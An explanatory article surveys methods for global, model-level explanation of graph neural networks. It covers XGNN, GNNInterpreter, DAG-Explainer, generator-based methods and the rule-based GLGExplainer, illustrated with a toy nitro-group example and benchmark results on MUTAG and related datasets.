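# Global Explanations of Graph Neural Networks and Whether They Reproduce Training

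## Explaining one prediction and explaining the whole model

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. The graph consists of nodes, the edges that join them, and some numbers attached to each node. A molecule can be represented this way, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and so can a sentence, with words as nodes and grammatical links as edges. A GNN trained on labelled molecules can predict whether new ones are likely to cause genetic mutations. Nobody can tell how it does this by reading its parameters, and since about 2019 researchers have built methods to explain it.

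Most of these methods give a local (or "instance-level") explanation, which accounts for one prediction, usually with a small subgraph of the input. A smaller group aims for a global (or "model-level") explanation, which describes what the model has learned about a class or task across all inputs. Researchers disagree about what a global explanation should consist of. Some produce graphs that the model scores highly, some extract rules that match its decisions, some train the explanation together with the model, and some look for a few graphs that would train a similar model. Nian, Chang and colleagues (2023) take the last approach in *Globally Interpretable Graph Learning via Distribution Matching*, which appeared at the ACM Web Conference in 2024. They argue that earlier global methods fail to recover the training procedure and that their own succeeds.

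### From a graph to a prediction

A program stores a graph of *n* nodes as two tables. The adjacency matrix *A* has *n* rows and *n* columns, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix *X* has one row of numbers per node. For a molecule, the row may record only which element the atom is.

The GNN processes these tables in layers. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, split each layer into three operations, which together go by the name of message passing. The layer computes a message along each edge from the vectors at its two ends, each node combines the messages from its neighbours, and the node then updates its own vector from the result. Three layers therefore carry information across three edges. In the widely used version that Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced,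 the graph convolutional network or GCN, a whole layer fits on one line:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

$H^{(l)}$ holds the node vectors at layer *l*, starting from *X*. $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix plus a link from each node to itself, which preserves some of the node's own information. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix containing the number of links each node has, and dividing by the square roots of these numbers prevents well-connected nodes from having too much influence. $W^{(l)}$ contains the trained parameters, and σ is a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

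The nitro group (NO₂), which chemists associate with mutagenic molecules, has a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens. Each row of *X* lists (nitrogen, oxygen), so for the atoms in the order oxygen, nitrogen, oxygen, the rows are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Counting self-links, each oxygen has two links and the nitrogen has three. The formula gives a link between nodes *i* and *j* the weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ is the number of links at node *i*. An oxygen's self-link therefore has weight 1/2, the nitrogen's has weight 1/3, and each bond has weight $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.408$. After mixing, each oxygen has the values (0.408, 0.5) and the nitrogen has (0.333, 0.816). For this example, *W* is picked by hand to turn (*a*, *b*) into (*a* + *b*, *a* − *b*). The oxygens become (0.908, −0.092) and the nitrogen (1.150, −0.483), and zeroing the negatives leaves (0.908, 0) and (1.150, 0).

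The GNN then averages the three node vectors, a step called pooling, to get one vector for the whole graph, (0.989, 0). This vector is the graph's embedding, which a classifier turns into a score for each class. In this example, the score for "mutagenic" is the first number in the embedding, and the score for "non-mutagenic" is six times the second, so the scores are 0.989 and 0. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which gives "mutagenic" a probability of 73%.

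In a real GNN, training finds the weights. It begins from random values and repeats one step many times: run the model on some labelled graphs, measure its error with a loss function *L*, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With θ for the parameters and η for the step size,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

If the label of the nitro example is "mutagenic", the standard cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.729, or 0.316, and one training step with η = 0.1 raises the classifier's weight on the first number from 1 to about 1.027. The training trajectory is the sequence of parameter settings from initialisation to the end of training. The data affect the model only through these training steps, and the finished parameters contain no record of which graphs caused which changes.

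### What a local explanation is

GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, leaves the trained GNN untouched and looks for the few edges on which a prediction depends. Trying every subgraph is hopeless, since a graph with *m* edges has $2^m$ subsets of them. The method instead attaches an adjustable number to each edge and collects these in a matrix *M*. A sigmoid function σ squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1, and the GNN runs on the weakened graph $A \odot \sigma(M)$, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Gradient descent then adjusts *M*, and only *M*, to minimise

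$$-\log P_\Phi\left(Y = \hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\right)$$

Here Φ is the trained model and ŷ the prediction under study. A penalty on the total size of the mask discourages keeping edges, and another pushes the mask's entries towards 0 or 1. The edges whose mask values end above a threshold form the explanation. A second mask can select node features in the same way.

In the nitro example, deleting either bond leaves the probability at 73%, while deleting both drops it to 27% and flips the prediction. A small mask will therefore keep one bond. Whether that is a good explanation depends on the test. *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of explanation methods, defines two tests over a set of graphs. If $G_S$ is the explanation of graph *G*, sufficiency is the share of graphs for which $\Phi(G_S) = \Phi(G)$, meaning that the subgraph alone keeps the prediction.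 Necessity is the share for which $\Phi(G - G_S) \neq \Phi(G)$, meaning that removing the subgraph changes the prediction. The single bond is sufficient but not necessary, because the other bond also keeps the prediction. The same problem can arise with whole nitro groups when a molecule has two.

### Why a pile of local explanations is not a global one

An analyst could run GNNExplainer on every molecule in the mutagenic class and study the results. The subgraphs would differ because the molecules differ, and some would differ by chance. Kosan and colleagues point out that two runs of one explainer on the same GNN, with different random seeds, give dissimilar explanations. Someone still has to decide which differences matter and describe the common pattern. Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, call this one-by-one inspection cumbersome and time-consuming. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020),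 in the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, likewise expect local methods to need more expert supervision. But they also say that local explanations come from real inputs and are easier to understand, whereas the patterns a global method generates may not exist in the real world.

A bigger problem than labour is that a local explanation contains no comparison with the other class. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) examines a molecule in which GNNExplainer marked a carbon ring and part of a nitro group. Carbon rings are common in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules, so the ring does not separate the classes. A hundred explanations of mutagenic molecules, all containing rings, would not reveal this.

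Ying and colleagues tried to automate the step from explaining single predictions to explaining a class. Working with nodes that share a label, they pick a reference node near the mean embedding of the class, align the other nodes' explanations with its explanation, and take the median of the aligned adjacency matrices as a prototype. They applied this to ten explanations from one class, and noted that alignment is difficult because neighbourhoods vary within a class. It is close to finding a maximum common subgraph, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in general. Luo, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, object that such steps are ad hoc, added afterwards and not optimised in training. A median can also drop part of a rule. If a model calls a molecule mutagenic when it contains either an NO₂ or an NH₂ group,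 a median over mostly NO₂ explanations will leave out the NH₂ group.

Two methods fall between explaining one prediction and explaining the whole model, because they share parameters across instances. PGExplainer, from Luo and colleagues, replaces the separate mask for each graph with one small neural network that takes the vectors of an edge's two end nodes and outputs the edge's importance. After training on many graphs at once, the network explains a new graph without further fitting, up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer. *Towards Multi-Grained Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, introduces ReFine, which trains one such network per class. An added loss term makes explanations more similar within a class and more different between classes. A second stage then fine-tunes the result on individual graphs.

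Evidence is mixed on whether sharing knowledge across inputs improves explanations. Luo and colleagues scored PGExplainer's edge rankings against known motifs, the small subgraphs that determine the label, and found a relative gain of up to 24.7% over the best earlier method on graph classification. Wang and colleagues fed only the top-ranked edges to the GNN and measured how often its prediction stayed the same, using subgraphs that kept from a tenth to all of the edges. On a set of 4,337 molecules, PGExplainer scored 0.631, well below GNNExplainer's 0.895, while the class-wise stage of ReFine reached 0.945 and the full method 0.955. The two papers explained different GNNs, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but finding the motif a chemist would name is evidently different from preserving the model's prediction. Both PGExplainer and ReFine still return a subgraph of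 one input at a time, and the knowledge they share across a class is stored in the weights of another neural network, where a reader cannot see it.

### Three questions about a whole model

A global explanation describes what a trained GNN, called the target model, has learned about a class over all inputs, in a form small enough for a person to read. This definition can be interpreted as at least three questions, each with a different answer for the toy network above.

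One can find what the finished model responds to most strongly by searching for the graph with the highest score. That graph might not contain a nitro group, because the model gives two bonded oxygen atoms without any nitrogen a 73.1% probability of being mutagenic, slightly above the 72.9% it gives the nitro group.

One can ask what rule the network's decisions follow. The toy network classifies a molecule as mutagenic whenever the first number of the embedding exceeds six times the second, that is, unless enough of the molecule's nitrogen atoms lack oxygen neighbours. A reader could not learn this rule from the pair of oxygens or the nitro group.

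One can also ask what in the data made training produce this model. The weights are not enough to answer this, since they might result from a training set whose harmless molecules contain nitrogen without oxygen, or from quite different sets. Nian and colleagues relate this question to who is asking. A user of a published model can inspect only the final parameters. Its developer also has the training data and the whole training trajectory, and may care more about which patterns dominated training than about which patterns the final model recognises.

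### The datasets

Six datasets recur in tests of global methods. The figures below come from Nian and colleagues. The last column gives the test accuracy of the GCN they tried to explain, which has three layers and 256 numbers per node vector.

| Dataset | What the graphs are | Classes | Graphs | Average nodes | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Molecules, by mutagenic effect on a bacterium | 2 | 188 | 17.9 | 88.6% |
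| BA-Motif | Random graphs with a "house" or a five-node cycle attached | 2 | 1,000 | 25 | 100% |
| BA-LRP | Random graphs with edges concentrated on a few nodes or spread evenly | 2 | 20,000 | 20 | 98.0% |
| Shape | Lollipops, wheels, grids and stars | 4 | 100 | 53.4 | 100% |
| Graph-Twitter | Tweets, by sentiment | 3 | 4,998 | 21.1 | 61.4% |
| Graph-SST5 | Review sentences, by rating | 5 | 8,544 | 19.9 | 44.4% |

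"BA" stands for Barabási–Albert, a method for generating random graphs in which new nodes attach preferentially to nodes that already have many edges. Luo and colleagues built BA-Motif under the name BA-2motifs, and BA-LRP comes from Thomas Schnake and colleagues' *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020). The correct pattern in these two datasets and in Shape is known by construction, so it is easy to check whether an explanation has found it. Their nodes have no features, so Nian and colleagues use each node's index number instead. Renumbering a graph's nodes can therefore change the model's output.

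Yuan and colleagues made the two sentiment sets by converting sentences to graphs, with a 768-number word embedding at each node. The full versions are larger than those in the table. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists 6,940 graphs for Graph-Twitter and 11,855 for Graph-SST5. The GCN mislabels more than half of the Graph-SST5 test sentences, and a faithful explanation has to account for these mistakes as well as the correct predictions.

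Different datasets sometimes share a name. The GNNExplainer and PGExplainer papers use "MUTAG" for the set of 4,337 molecules that Kosan and colleagues call Mutagenicity and list separately from MUTAG. Wang and Shen also test on a dataset called Shape, but theirs has a fifth class of random graphs and far fewer edges per graph, so scores on the two Shape datasets cannot be compared directly.

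## Showing the graphs a trained model scores most highly

The first global explanation method for GNNs constructs, for each class, a graph that the target model scores as highly as possible. If the best graph for the mutagenic class contains nitro groups, the model has presumably learned to detect nitro groups, and a chemist can judge whether that is a sound basis for its predictions. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, wrote the aim as

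$$G^* = \arg\max_G\, P(f(G) = c)$$

where *f* is the target model, *c* is the class, and *G* can be any graph at all, including one that occurs nowhere in the data.

The idea comes from research on image classifiers, where one freezes the network, starts from random pixels and adjusts them by gradient ascent until the class score stops rising. Yuan and colleagues give three reasons why this does not work for graphs. First, an edge is either present or absent, so there is no gradient to follow. Second, a graph with fractional edges is hard to draw or read, whereas a strange image can still show a recognisable pattern. Third, gradient ascent cannot directly enforce a rule such as "carbon forms at most four bonds".

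### XGNN: adding one edge at a time

XGNN avoids gradients on the graph by using reinforcement learning to train a second network, the generator, to build graphs. The generator starts from one node, usually a carbon atom when the data are molecules, and adds one edge per step. Each edge starts at a node already in the graph and ends either at another node in the graph or at a new node from a candidate set, which has one node for each atom type. One step can therefore close a ring or attach a new atom. To choose the edge, the generator first uses graph convolutions to compute a vector for every node in the graph and the candidate set. A small network turns these vectors into probabilities for the starting node, and the generator samples one. Another small network then does the same for the end node.

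The reward for a step that produces the graph $G_{t+1}$ is

$$R_t = \left[p_c(G_{t+1}) - \tfrac{1}{\ell}\right] + \lambda_1\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[p_c(\hat{G}_i) - \tfrac{1}{\ell}\right] + \lambda_2 R_{\text{rule}}$$

Here $p_c$ is the target model's probability for the class and ℓ is the number of classes, so a graph's score is positive only if its probability exceeds 1/ℓ. The middle term averages the scores of the graphs $\hat{G}_i$, which the generator produces by completing the partial graph *m* times (ten in the experiments). The last term is negative if the step breaks a hand-written rule, for instance by giving an atom more bonds than its valency permits. With two classes and $\lambda_1 = 1$, a legal step to a graph with probability 0.7, whose completions have an average probability of 0.9, gets a reward of (0.7 − 0.5) + (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.6. Training makes steps with high rewards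 more likely, and XGNN undoes any step with a negative reward.

Yuan and colleagues first tested XGNN on Is_Acyclic, a synthetic dataset whose two classes are graphs with and without cycles. Every graph XGNN built for the cyclic class contained a cycle, and none of those for the acyclic class did. On MUTAG, carbon rings and nitro groups were common in the graphs for the mutagenic class, which agrees with the chemistry. Chlorine was common in the non-mutagenic graphs, which suggested that the model associated chlorine with that class. But when the generator started from other atoms, it also produced graphs with chlorine that the model classified as mutagenic. A single high-scoring graph is therefore one example of what the model assigns to a class, and doesn't establish that the atoms in it generally indicate that class.

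### GNNInterpreter: gradient ascent on edge probabilities

Wang and Shen object that validity rules take expertise to write, and that in many domains nobody can write them as a program. Their method, GNNInterpreter, uses the target model's own embeddings instead. It maximises

$$L(G) = \phi_c(G) + \mu\,\cos\left(\psi(G),\, \bar{\psi}_c\right)$$

where $\phi_c$ is the class score before softmax, ψ(*G*) is the embedding of the graph, and $\bar{\psi}_c$ is the average embedding of the training graphs in the class. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The user sets the weight μ.

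GNNInterpreter makes gradient ascent possible by learning a probability $\theta_{ij}$ for the edge between each pair of nodes *i* and *j*. The edges occur independently of one another, which makes the explanation a Gilbert random graph. Node types are independent too. Wang and Shen chose this model partly because it does not fix the number of edges in advance. They concede that independence may not hold in real data, but argue that the probabilities still influence each other during optimisation, since the gradient for one edge passes through the message passing of the whole graph. This influence affects the learned probabilities, but the edges of the final graph are still drawn independently. If an atom has room for one more bond and two candidate bonds each have a probability of one half, the draw includes both a quarter of the time and neither another quarter.

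A drawn edge is still 0 or 1, so the method needs a smooth substitute. This is the continuous relaxation:

$$\tilde{a}_{ij} = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left[\log\frac{\theta_{ij}}{1-\theta_{ij}} + \log\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\right]\right)$$

The number ε is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and τ is a temperature. If θ = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, the bracket is 1.386 − 0.847 = 0.539. The edge then gets the value 0.63 at τ = 1 and 0.995, almost a whole edge, at τ = 0.1. With ε = 0.1 the bracket is negative, and at τ = 0.1 the edge's value is close to 0. The bracket is positive whenever ε exceeds 0.2, so at τ = 0.1 the edge's value is close to 1 in about 80% of draws, which matches θ. Yet for any given ε, the edge's value changes smoothly with θ, so the gradient exists.

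GNNInterpreter has the target model pass messages between every pair of nodes, weighted by these soft edges. It averages the objective over several draws, adjusts all the probabilities to increase that average, and repeats. A "budget" penalty limits the expected number of edges, and another term favors connected graphs. Finally, the method draws an ordinary graph from the learned probabilities.

To compare their method with XGNN on MUTAG, Wang and Shen generated 1,000 explanation graphs per class with each method and averaged the probability that the target model assigned to the intended class. They also scored 1,000 random graphs.

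| Graphs | Mutagenic | Non-mutagenic | Training time per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGNN | 0.986 | 0.991 | 128 s |
| GNNInterpreter | 1.000 | 1.000 | 12 s |
| Random | 0.068 | 0.932 | – |

GNNInterpreter is about ten times faster, but the difference in probability is small. The model classifies nearly all of the random graphs as non-mutagenic, so a high score for that class is little evidence of a learned pattern. Wang and Shen suspected this because their own explanation of the non-mutagenic class had no distinctive structure and still scored 1.

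On Is_Acyclic, Wang and Shen's method scored 0.999 for the cyclic class and XGNN scored 0.076. XGNN never produced a graph of more than two nodes, despite long tuning. This contradicts the original XGNN results, but Wang and Shen had to train their own GNN because the published files did not include the definition of the original one. The result is better evidence that XGNN is hard to tune than that it cannot explain such a model.

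The best argument for this approach is that GNNInterpreter uncovered a fault that test accuracy had not revealed. Wang and Shen had a GNN with 99.6% test accuracy that recognised small coloured motifs attached to larger graphs. One motif, House-X, is a five-node house with both diagonals of its square drawn in. The graph GNNInterpreter produced for this class scored 1 but was not a House-X. After comparing the two, Wang and Shen guessed that the model relied only on how many neighbours of other colours certain nodes had. They found eight false motifs that would meet this criterion and attached each to the same 5,000 base graphs. For each false motif, the model labelled between 2,749 and 4,403 of the 5,000 graphs as House-X.

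### A maximum far from any real graph

The main objection is that the highest-scoring graph may be unlike any the model will ever receive. A toy model can illustrate this. It sums over nodes, whereas the network in the previous section averages over them. The toy model counts the nitro groups in a molecule, *k*, and gives the mutagenic class the score 2*k* − 3, which a sigmoid turns into a probability. In this example, no real molecule in the data has more than three nitro groups.

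| Nitro groups | Score | Probability of "mutagenic" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 26.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 95.3% |
| 5 | 7 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 17 | over 99.9999% |

A search limited to 40 non-hydrogen atoms can produce a chain of ten carbons with a nitro group on each. Valency rules allow this graph, and it scores higher than every molecule in the data. It correctly shows that nitro groups raise the score. But it wrongly suggests that the model requires many of them, and it doesn't show that the decision changes when a second group is added.

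GNNInterpreter shows the same tendency. Its explanation of the mutagenic class contains five nitro groups, while XGNN's contains one. Wang and Shen consider this an advantage of their method because molecules with more nitro groups are more likely to be mutagenic. They say the budget penalty is meant to stop explanations from growing indefinitely by repeating a pattern.

The embedding term is their main reply to the objection, and it clearly helped in one test. Without it, the graph for the mutagenic class scored much higher but no longer contained a nitro group. The toy model shows why the term may still be too weak. Let the embedding be (nitro groups, carbon atoms), with a class average of (2, 10). The ten-group graph has the embedding (10, 10), whose cosine with the average is 0.83. Cutting it back to two groups would raise the cosine by 0.17 and lower the score by 16, so μ would have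 to exceed 95 before the realistic graph had the higher objective value. The cosine also ignores length, so a molecule with ten nitro groups and fifty carbons matches the average perfectly.

Real models give similar results. *GIN-Graph* (Yue, Qu and Gan, 2025) shows two graphs that a GNN trained on MUTAG classifies as non-mutagenic with nearly 100% probability, both with a cosine above 0.9. In the first, almost every atom is bonded to every other atom, and the second is close to a simple chain. In *MAGE*, Yu and Gao (2024) found that 29.5% of the graphs XGNN generated for Mutagenicity were chemically valid molecules, compared with only 16% of GNNInterpreter's. XGNN at least limits the number of bonds per atom, whereas GNNInterpreter favors graphs close to an average embedding, and many different structures, including disconnected ones, can be close to it. XGNN does not generate bond types,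 so Yu and Gao gave all its bonds a default type, which may have affected its result.

### DAG-Explainer: choosing among subgraphs of the data

*On Data-Aware Global Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Lv and Chen, 2023) reports that XGNN's graphs for the mutagenic class all scored 1.0, but none of them occurred anywhere in MUTAG. One contained oxygen atoms with four and six bonds, though oxygen forms at most two. A high score can also mislead when the structure does occur in the data. GNNExplainer found a carbon ring with a nitro group attached, which scored 0.99998 for the mutagenic class. This structure occurred in 91.2% of the mutagenic molecules, but also in 84.1% of the non-mutagenic ones.

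Lv and Chen therefore ask that an explanation satisfy three criteria, each with its own measure:

- The model recognises it. *Faithfulness* is the model's score for the class when the structure is the whole input.
- It complies with the data. *Support* is the set of graphs that contain the structure and that the model assigns to the class.
- It discriminates between classes. *Denial* is the set of graphs that contain the structure but that the model assigns to another class.

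Their method, DAG-Explainer, does not generate graphs. It first mines the data for subgraphs of three to seven nodes that occur often enough, and then picks a set *E* of them that maximises

$$J(E) = F(E) + \lambda_1 S(E) + \lambda_2 D(E) + \lambda_3 Z(E)$$

*F* is the average faithfulness, *S* is the share of all graphs that support at least one member of the set, *D* is higher when denial is lower, and *Z* is higher when the set is smaller. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so the method builds one by repeatedly adding a random pick from the most useful candidates. After 1,000 runs, a vote selects the final set. The guarantee on how close this set is to the best one is weak when there are many candidates, but on synthetic data small enough for an exhaustive search, the method's final answers matched those of the search.

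For a GCN trained on MUTAG, DAG-Explainer returned four substructures. Each scored 1.0, and none appeared in a molecule that the model classified as non-mutagenic. Lv and Chen's leading example of a good explanation is a carbon atom joined to two oxygens, not the nitro group that chemists would name. The model may rely on this structure, but MUTAG has only 188 molecules, and some structures in a dataset that small will be confined to one class by chance. The mining step keeps any structure found in at least 1% of the molecules, so a structure that occurs in only two can become a candidate.

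Lv and Chen also tested whether the explanations help people. They showed 40 computer science postgraduates 20 molecules and asked which ones the GCN would classify as mutagenic. The students were right 62.3% of the time with DAG-Explainer's structures and 55.2% with XGNN's graphs. Those who saw XGNN's graphs selected only 1.5 molecules on average and missed 92% of the ones the model classified as mutagenic, presumably because the molecules did not resemble the graphs. Students who saw DAG-Explainer's more realistic structures did better but still missed 65%, so they could not predict the model's output well.

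### Generators that learn from real graphs

Mining finds only graphs already in the data, so its results are always realistic but never new. Several later methods instead train a generator on real graphs so that it can produce new graphs that resemble them.

Yu and Gao's method, MAGE, builds molecules from fragments of the training molecules, such as rings. It selects the fragments most closely associated with the class and trains a generator to join them. When the same fragments fit together in several ways, it chooses the arrangement that the target model scores highest. All the molecules it generated on six datasets were chemically valid. On Mutagenicity, their average class probability was 0.996, compared with 0.941 for XGNN and 0.924 for GNNInterpreter.

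GIN-Graph uses a generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. A generator turns random numbers into an adjacency matrix and a feature matrix, and a discriminator learns to tell the generated graphs from real ones of the class. The generator minimises

$$L_G + \lambda\, L_c(f(\hat{g}),\, c)$$

$L_G$ is low when the discriminator classifies the generated graph $\hat{g}$ as real, and $L_c$ is the target model's cross-entropy loss for the intended class. Gradients reach the generator through a relaxation like GNNInterpreter's. In the toy case, a discriminator trained only on molecules with up to three nitro groups should easily identify one with ten as fake.

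Yue and colleagues then filter the output with a validation score, $v = \sqrt[3]{s\,p\,d}$. Here *s* is the cosine similarity to the class's average embedding, *p* is the class probability, and *d* falls towards 0 as the ratio of edges to nodes moves away from the class average. In MUTAG's non-mutagenic class, this ratio averages 1.12 with a standard deviation of 0.044. A chain of 20 atoms has 19 bonds and a ratio of 0.95, almost four standard deviations below that average, so *d* is about 0.0006. Even with *p* = 1 and *s* = 0.9, the chain's validation score is only 0.08.

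GIN-Graph's ten best graphs for the mutagenic class averaged 0.984 on this scale, higher than GNNInterpreter's, which failed outright on several other classes in these re-runs. But graphs score higher when they resemble real ones, and GIN-Graph's discriminator trains its generator to produce such graphs. GIN-Graph also failed on two classes of a dataset where the colour of a cycle's edges determines the class. Its ten best graphs averaged 0.007 for green cycles and 0.004 for the class without single-coloured cycles. On MUTAG, neither method showed that both NO₂ and NH₂ groups are evidence of mutagenicity.

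Diffusion models offer another way to learn from real graphs. They learn to undo random changes to a graph's nodes and edges, and can then turn noise into new graphs. *D4Explainer* (2023) applied them to GNN explanation. *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (Das and Heindorf, 2025) goes further in separating realism from the search for a high score. Its method, DiGNNExplainer, trains its diffusion models without using the target model, generates 1,536 graphs of six sizes, and keeps the one that the target model scores highest for each class. XGNN proposed the same search, but over all possible graphs instead of a sample of plausible ones. If the generator had learned the toy data well, the selected graph would have about three nitro groups.

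Das and Heindorf report the class probability alongside a second measure, the share of reference motifs that the explanation contains. On MUTAG, DiGNNExplainer had a class probability of 1.0 and a motif share of 0.425, compared with 0.952 and 0.367 for XGNN and 0.780 and 0.324 for GNNInterpreter. The two measures can differ widely. On a dataset of films, actors and directors, graphs from a simpler generator had an average class probability of 0.999 but contained only 36% of the reference motifs. For real datasets, though, the reference motifs come from an algorithm that finds densely connected groups of nodes in the data, so they reflect the data and not necessarily what the model uses. DiGNNExplainer is also much slower than GNNInterpreter. It took 6,910 seconds to explain the MUTAG model, nearly all of it to train the generators, while GNNInterpreter took five.

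### Explaining the model or describing the data

All these replies bring the explanation closer to the training data, which is a drawback because, as Yue and colleagues point out, a pattern the model has learned is different from a pattern in the dataset, although the two look alike when the model has learned well. A generator that imitates the mutagenic class will produce nitro groups because mutagenic molecules contain them, whether or not the model uses them. The class probability is a weak check on this. When Yu and Gao removed the part of MAGE's training loss that ties the generator to the model's predictions, the average probability on Mutagenicity was still 0.983 for one class and 0.989 for the other, although other steps of the method continued to use the model's scores.

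A realistic explanation can hide a model's flaws. For House-X, GIN-Graph produced the exact motif and GNNInterpreter did not, which Yue and colleagues count as a success. But if their GNN had the same flaw as Wang and Shen's, the exact motif would be the worse explanation, because it would not show that the model also accepts eight false motifs.

Relying on embedding similarity can even lead away from the pattern that matters. In Yue and colleagues' motif data, the GNN correctly classified at least 99% of the graphs in each motif class, but almost none once the motifs were deleted, so the motifs were clearly decisive. Yet the embedding of a motif alone lay far from those of the complete graphs, which have more than 50 nodes. An objective that rewards closeness to the class average therefore penalises the bare motif. GIN-Graph deals with this by first pruning nodes that the prediction does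 not need, but on MUTAG the pruning sometimes broke the carbon rings.

### What the highest score leaves out

A maximum is also only one graph, and very different graphs can have nearly the same score. *Generating Graphs for a Reason* (Teufel, Binz and Friederich, 2026) describes a graph generator that lets a user request both a target value and the motif that should produce it, because requesting the value alone returns a mixture of motifs. On synthetic graphs, 54% of the output met both conditions, compared with 4% when the generator received no request. The generator is meant for designing graphs, but the same ambiguity affects explanations. Like a median of local explanations, the highest-scoring graph may show only one of two groups of graphs that the model assigns to the same class.

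*DGPExplainer* (Hu, Fan and Li, 2026) explains GNNs for graphs that change over time. For each class, it looks for the sequence of graphs with the smallest total distance to the important subgraphs of all the examples, instead of the one the model scores most highly. This prototype shows what is typical of the class rather than what is extreme.

None of these methods considers how the model was trained. XGNN queries only the finished model. GNNInterpreter and DAG-Explainer also use the training graphs, but they process them with the finished model, and the generators learn from the data without reference to how the model changed during training. The highest-scoring graphs also may not contain what a new model would need to learn the task. In the toy case, the molecule with ten nitro groups would not teach a new model that two are enough, because that takes examples with one group and with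 two. Yuan and colleagues suggested retraining GNNs with generated graphs to correct a model's faults, but they did not try it. Nian and colleagues later trained new models on graphs from XGNN and GNNInterpreter, testing an ability that neither paper had claimed for its method.

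## Stating rules that reproduce the model's decisions

A high-scoring graph doesn't show how the patterns in it combine to produce a decision. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, built a dataset, BAMultiShapes, in which this matters. Each of its 1,000 random graphs has none, some or all of three motifs attached: a house, a grid and a wheel. A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains exactly two of the motifs, and to class 0 otherwise. If someone explains a perfect classifier by showing a graph with a house and a grid, the reader cannot tell that a wheel could replace either motif, or that adding a wheel would move the graph to class 0.

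A second group of methods therefore states a rule. If *H*, *G* and *W* mean that a graph contains a house, a grid and a wheel, the rule for class 1 is

$$(H \wedge G \wedge \neg W) \vee (H \wedge W \wedge \neg G) \vee (G \wedge W \wedge \neg H)$$

where ∧ is "and", ∨ is "or" and ¬ is "not". This is a Boolean formula, and the motifs are its concepts. A rule gives a label for every input, so anyone can compare it with the model on real data.

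### Rule fidelity

The usual measure is rule fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rule *r* gives the same label as the target model *f*:

$$\text{Fid}(r) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{G \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[r(G) = f(G)\right]$$

*D* is a set of test graphs, and the term in the sum is 1 when the two labels agree and 0 otherwise. Nobody retrains anything. As an example, take the rule "mutagenic if the molecule contains NO₂ or NH₂" and ten invented molecules:

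| Molecules | NO₂ | NH₂ | Rule | Model | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | no | mutagenic | mutagenic | 3 |
| 1 | yes | yes | mutagenic | mutagenic | 1 |
| 2 | no | yes | mutagenic | mutagenic | 2 |
| 1 | no | yes | mutagenic | harmless | 0 |
| 2 | no | no | harmless | harmless | 2 |
| 1 | no | no | harmless | mutagenic | 0 |

The rule agrees with the model on eight of the ten molecules, so its fidelity is 80%. A rule that called every molecule mutagenic would reach 70%, so this is only a modest improvement. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which measures agreement with the true labels. If the rule gave the true label for all ten molecules, its accuracy would be 100%, and it would describe the chemistry better than it describes the model.

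### GLGExplainer: a formula over clusters of local explanations

Azzolin and colleagues' method, GLGExplainer, starts with a local explanation of every graph. To get these explanations, they used PGExplainer, which scores each edge's importance, and dropped the edges that scored below a threshold. The remaining edges can form separate pieces, such as a house and a wheel from the same graph. A small GNN then turns each piece into a vector of ten numbers.

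The next step groups the pieces into concepts. Each concept has a prototype, which is a point in the same ten-dimensional space that starts at random and moves during training. If $d_j$ is the squared distance from a piece to prototype *j*, the piece belongs to that concept to the degree

$$s_j = \frac{x_j}{\sum_k x_k}, \qquad x_j = \frac{d_j + 1}{d_j + \epsilon}$$

with ε a tiny constant. A piece at squared distances of 0.1 and 2 from two prototypes has *x* values of 11 and 1.5, so it belongs to the first concept to a degree of 0.88. GLGExplainer rounds this up to full membership. It then describes each graph by a list of zeros and ones that records which concepts its pieces belong to.

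Finally, a small network called an E-LEN learns to predict the target model's label from this list. The list has only zeros and ones, and at most six entries in the paper's main tests, so the network's inputs and outputs form a short truth table that can be converted into a formula. The E-LEN, the prototypes and the GNN that embeds the pieces train together. Their loss penalises disagreement with the target model, prototypes far from every piece, and pieces far from every prototype. The user chooses the number of concepts.

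Azzolin and colleagues report a test fidelity of 0.96 on BAMultiShapes, 0.81 on Mutagenicity and 0.85 on a set of 1,760 networks of face-to-face contacts in a hospital, where the GNN predicts whether the person at the centre is a doctor or a nurse. These figures are for the E-LEN. Azzolin and colleagues compared the extracted formulas only with the true labels, which the formulas matched on 96%, 79% and 85% of the graphs respectively. On Mutagenicity the formula reduces to "contains a nitro group", so it leaves out NH₂.

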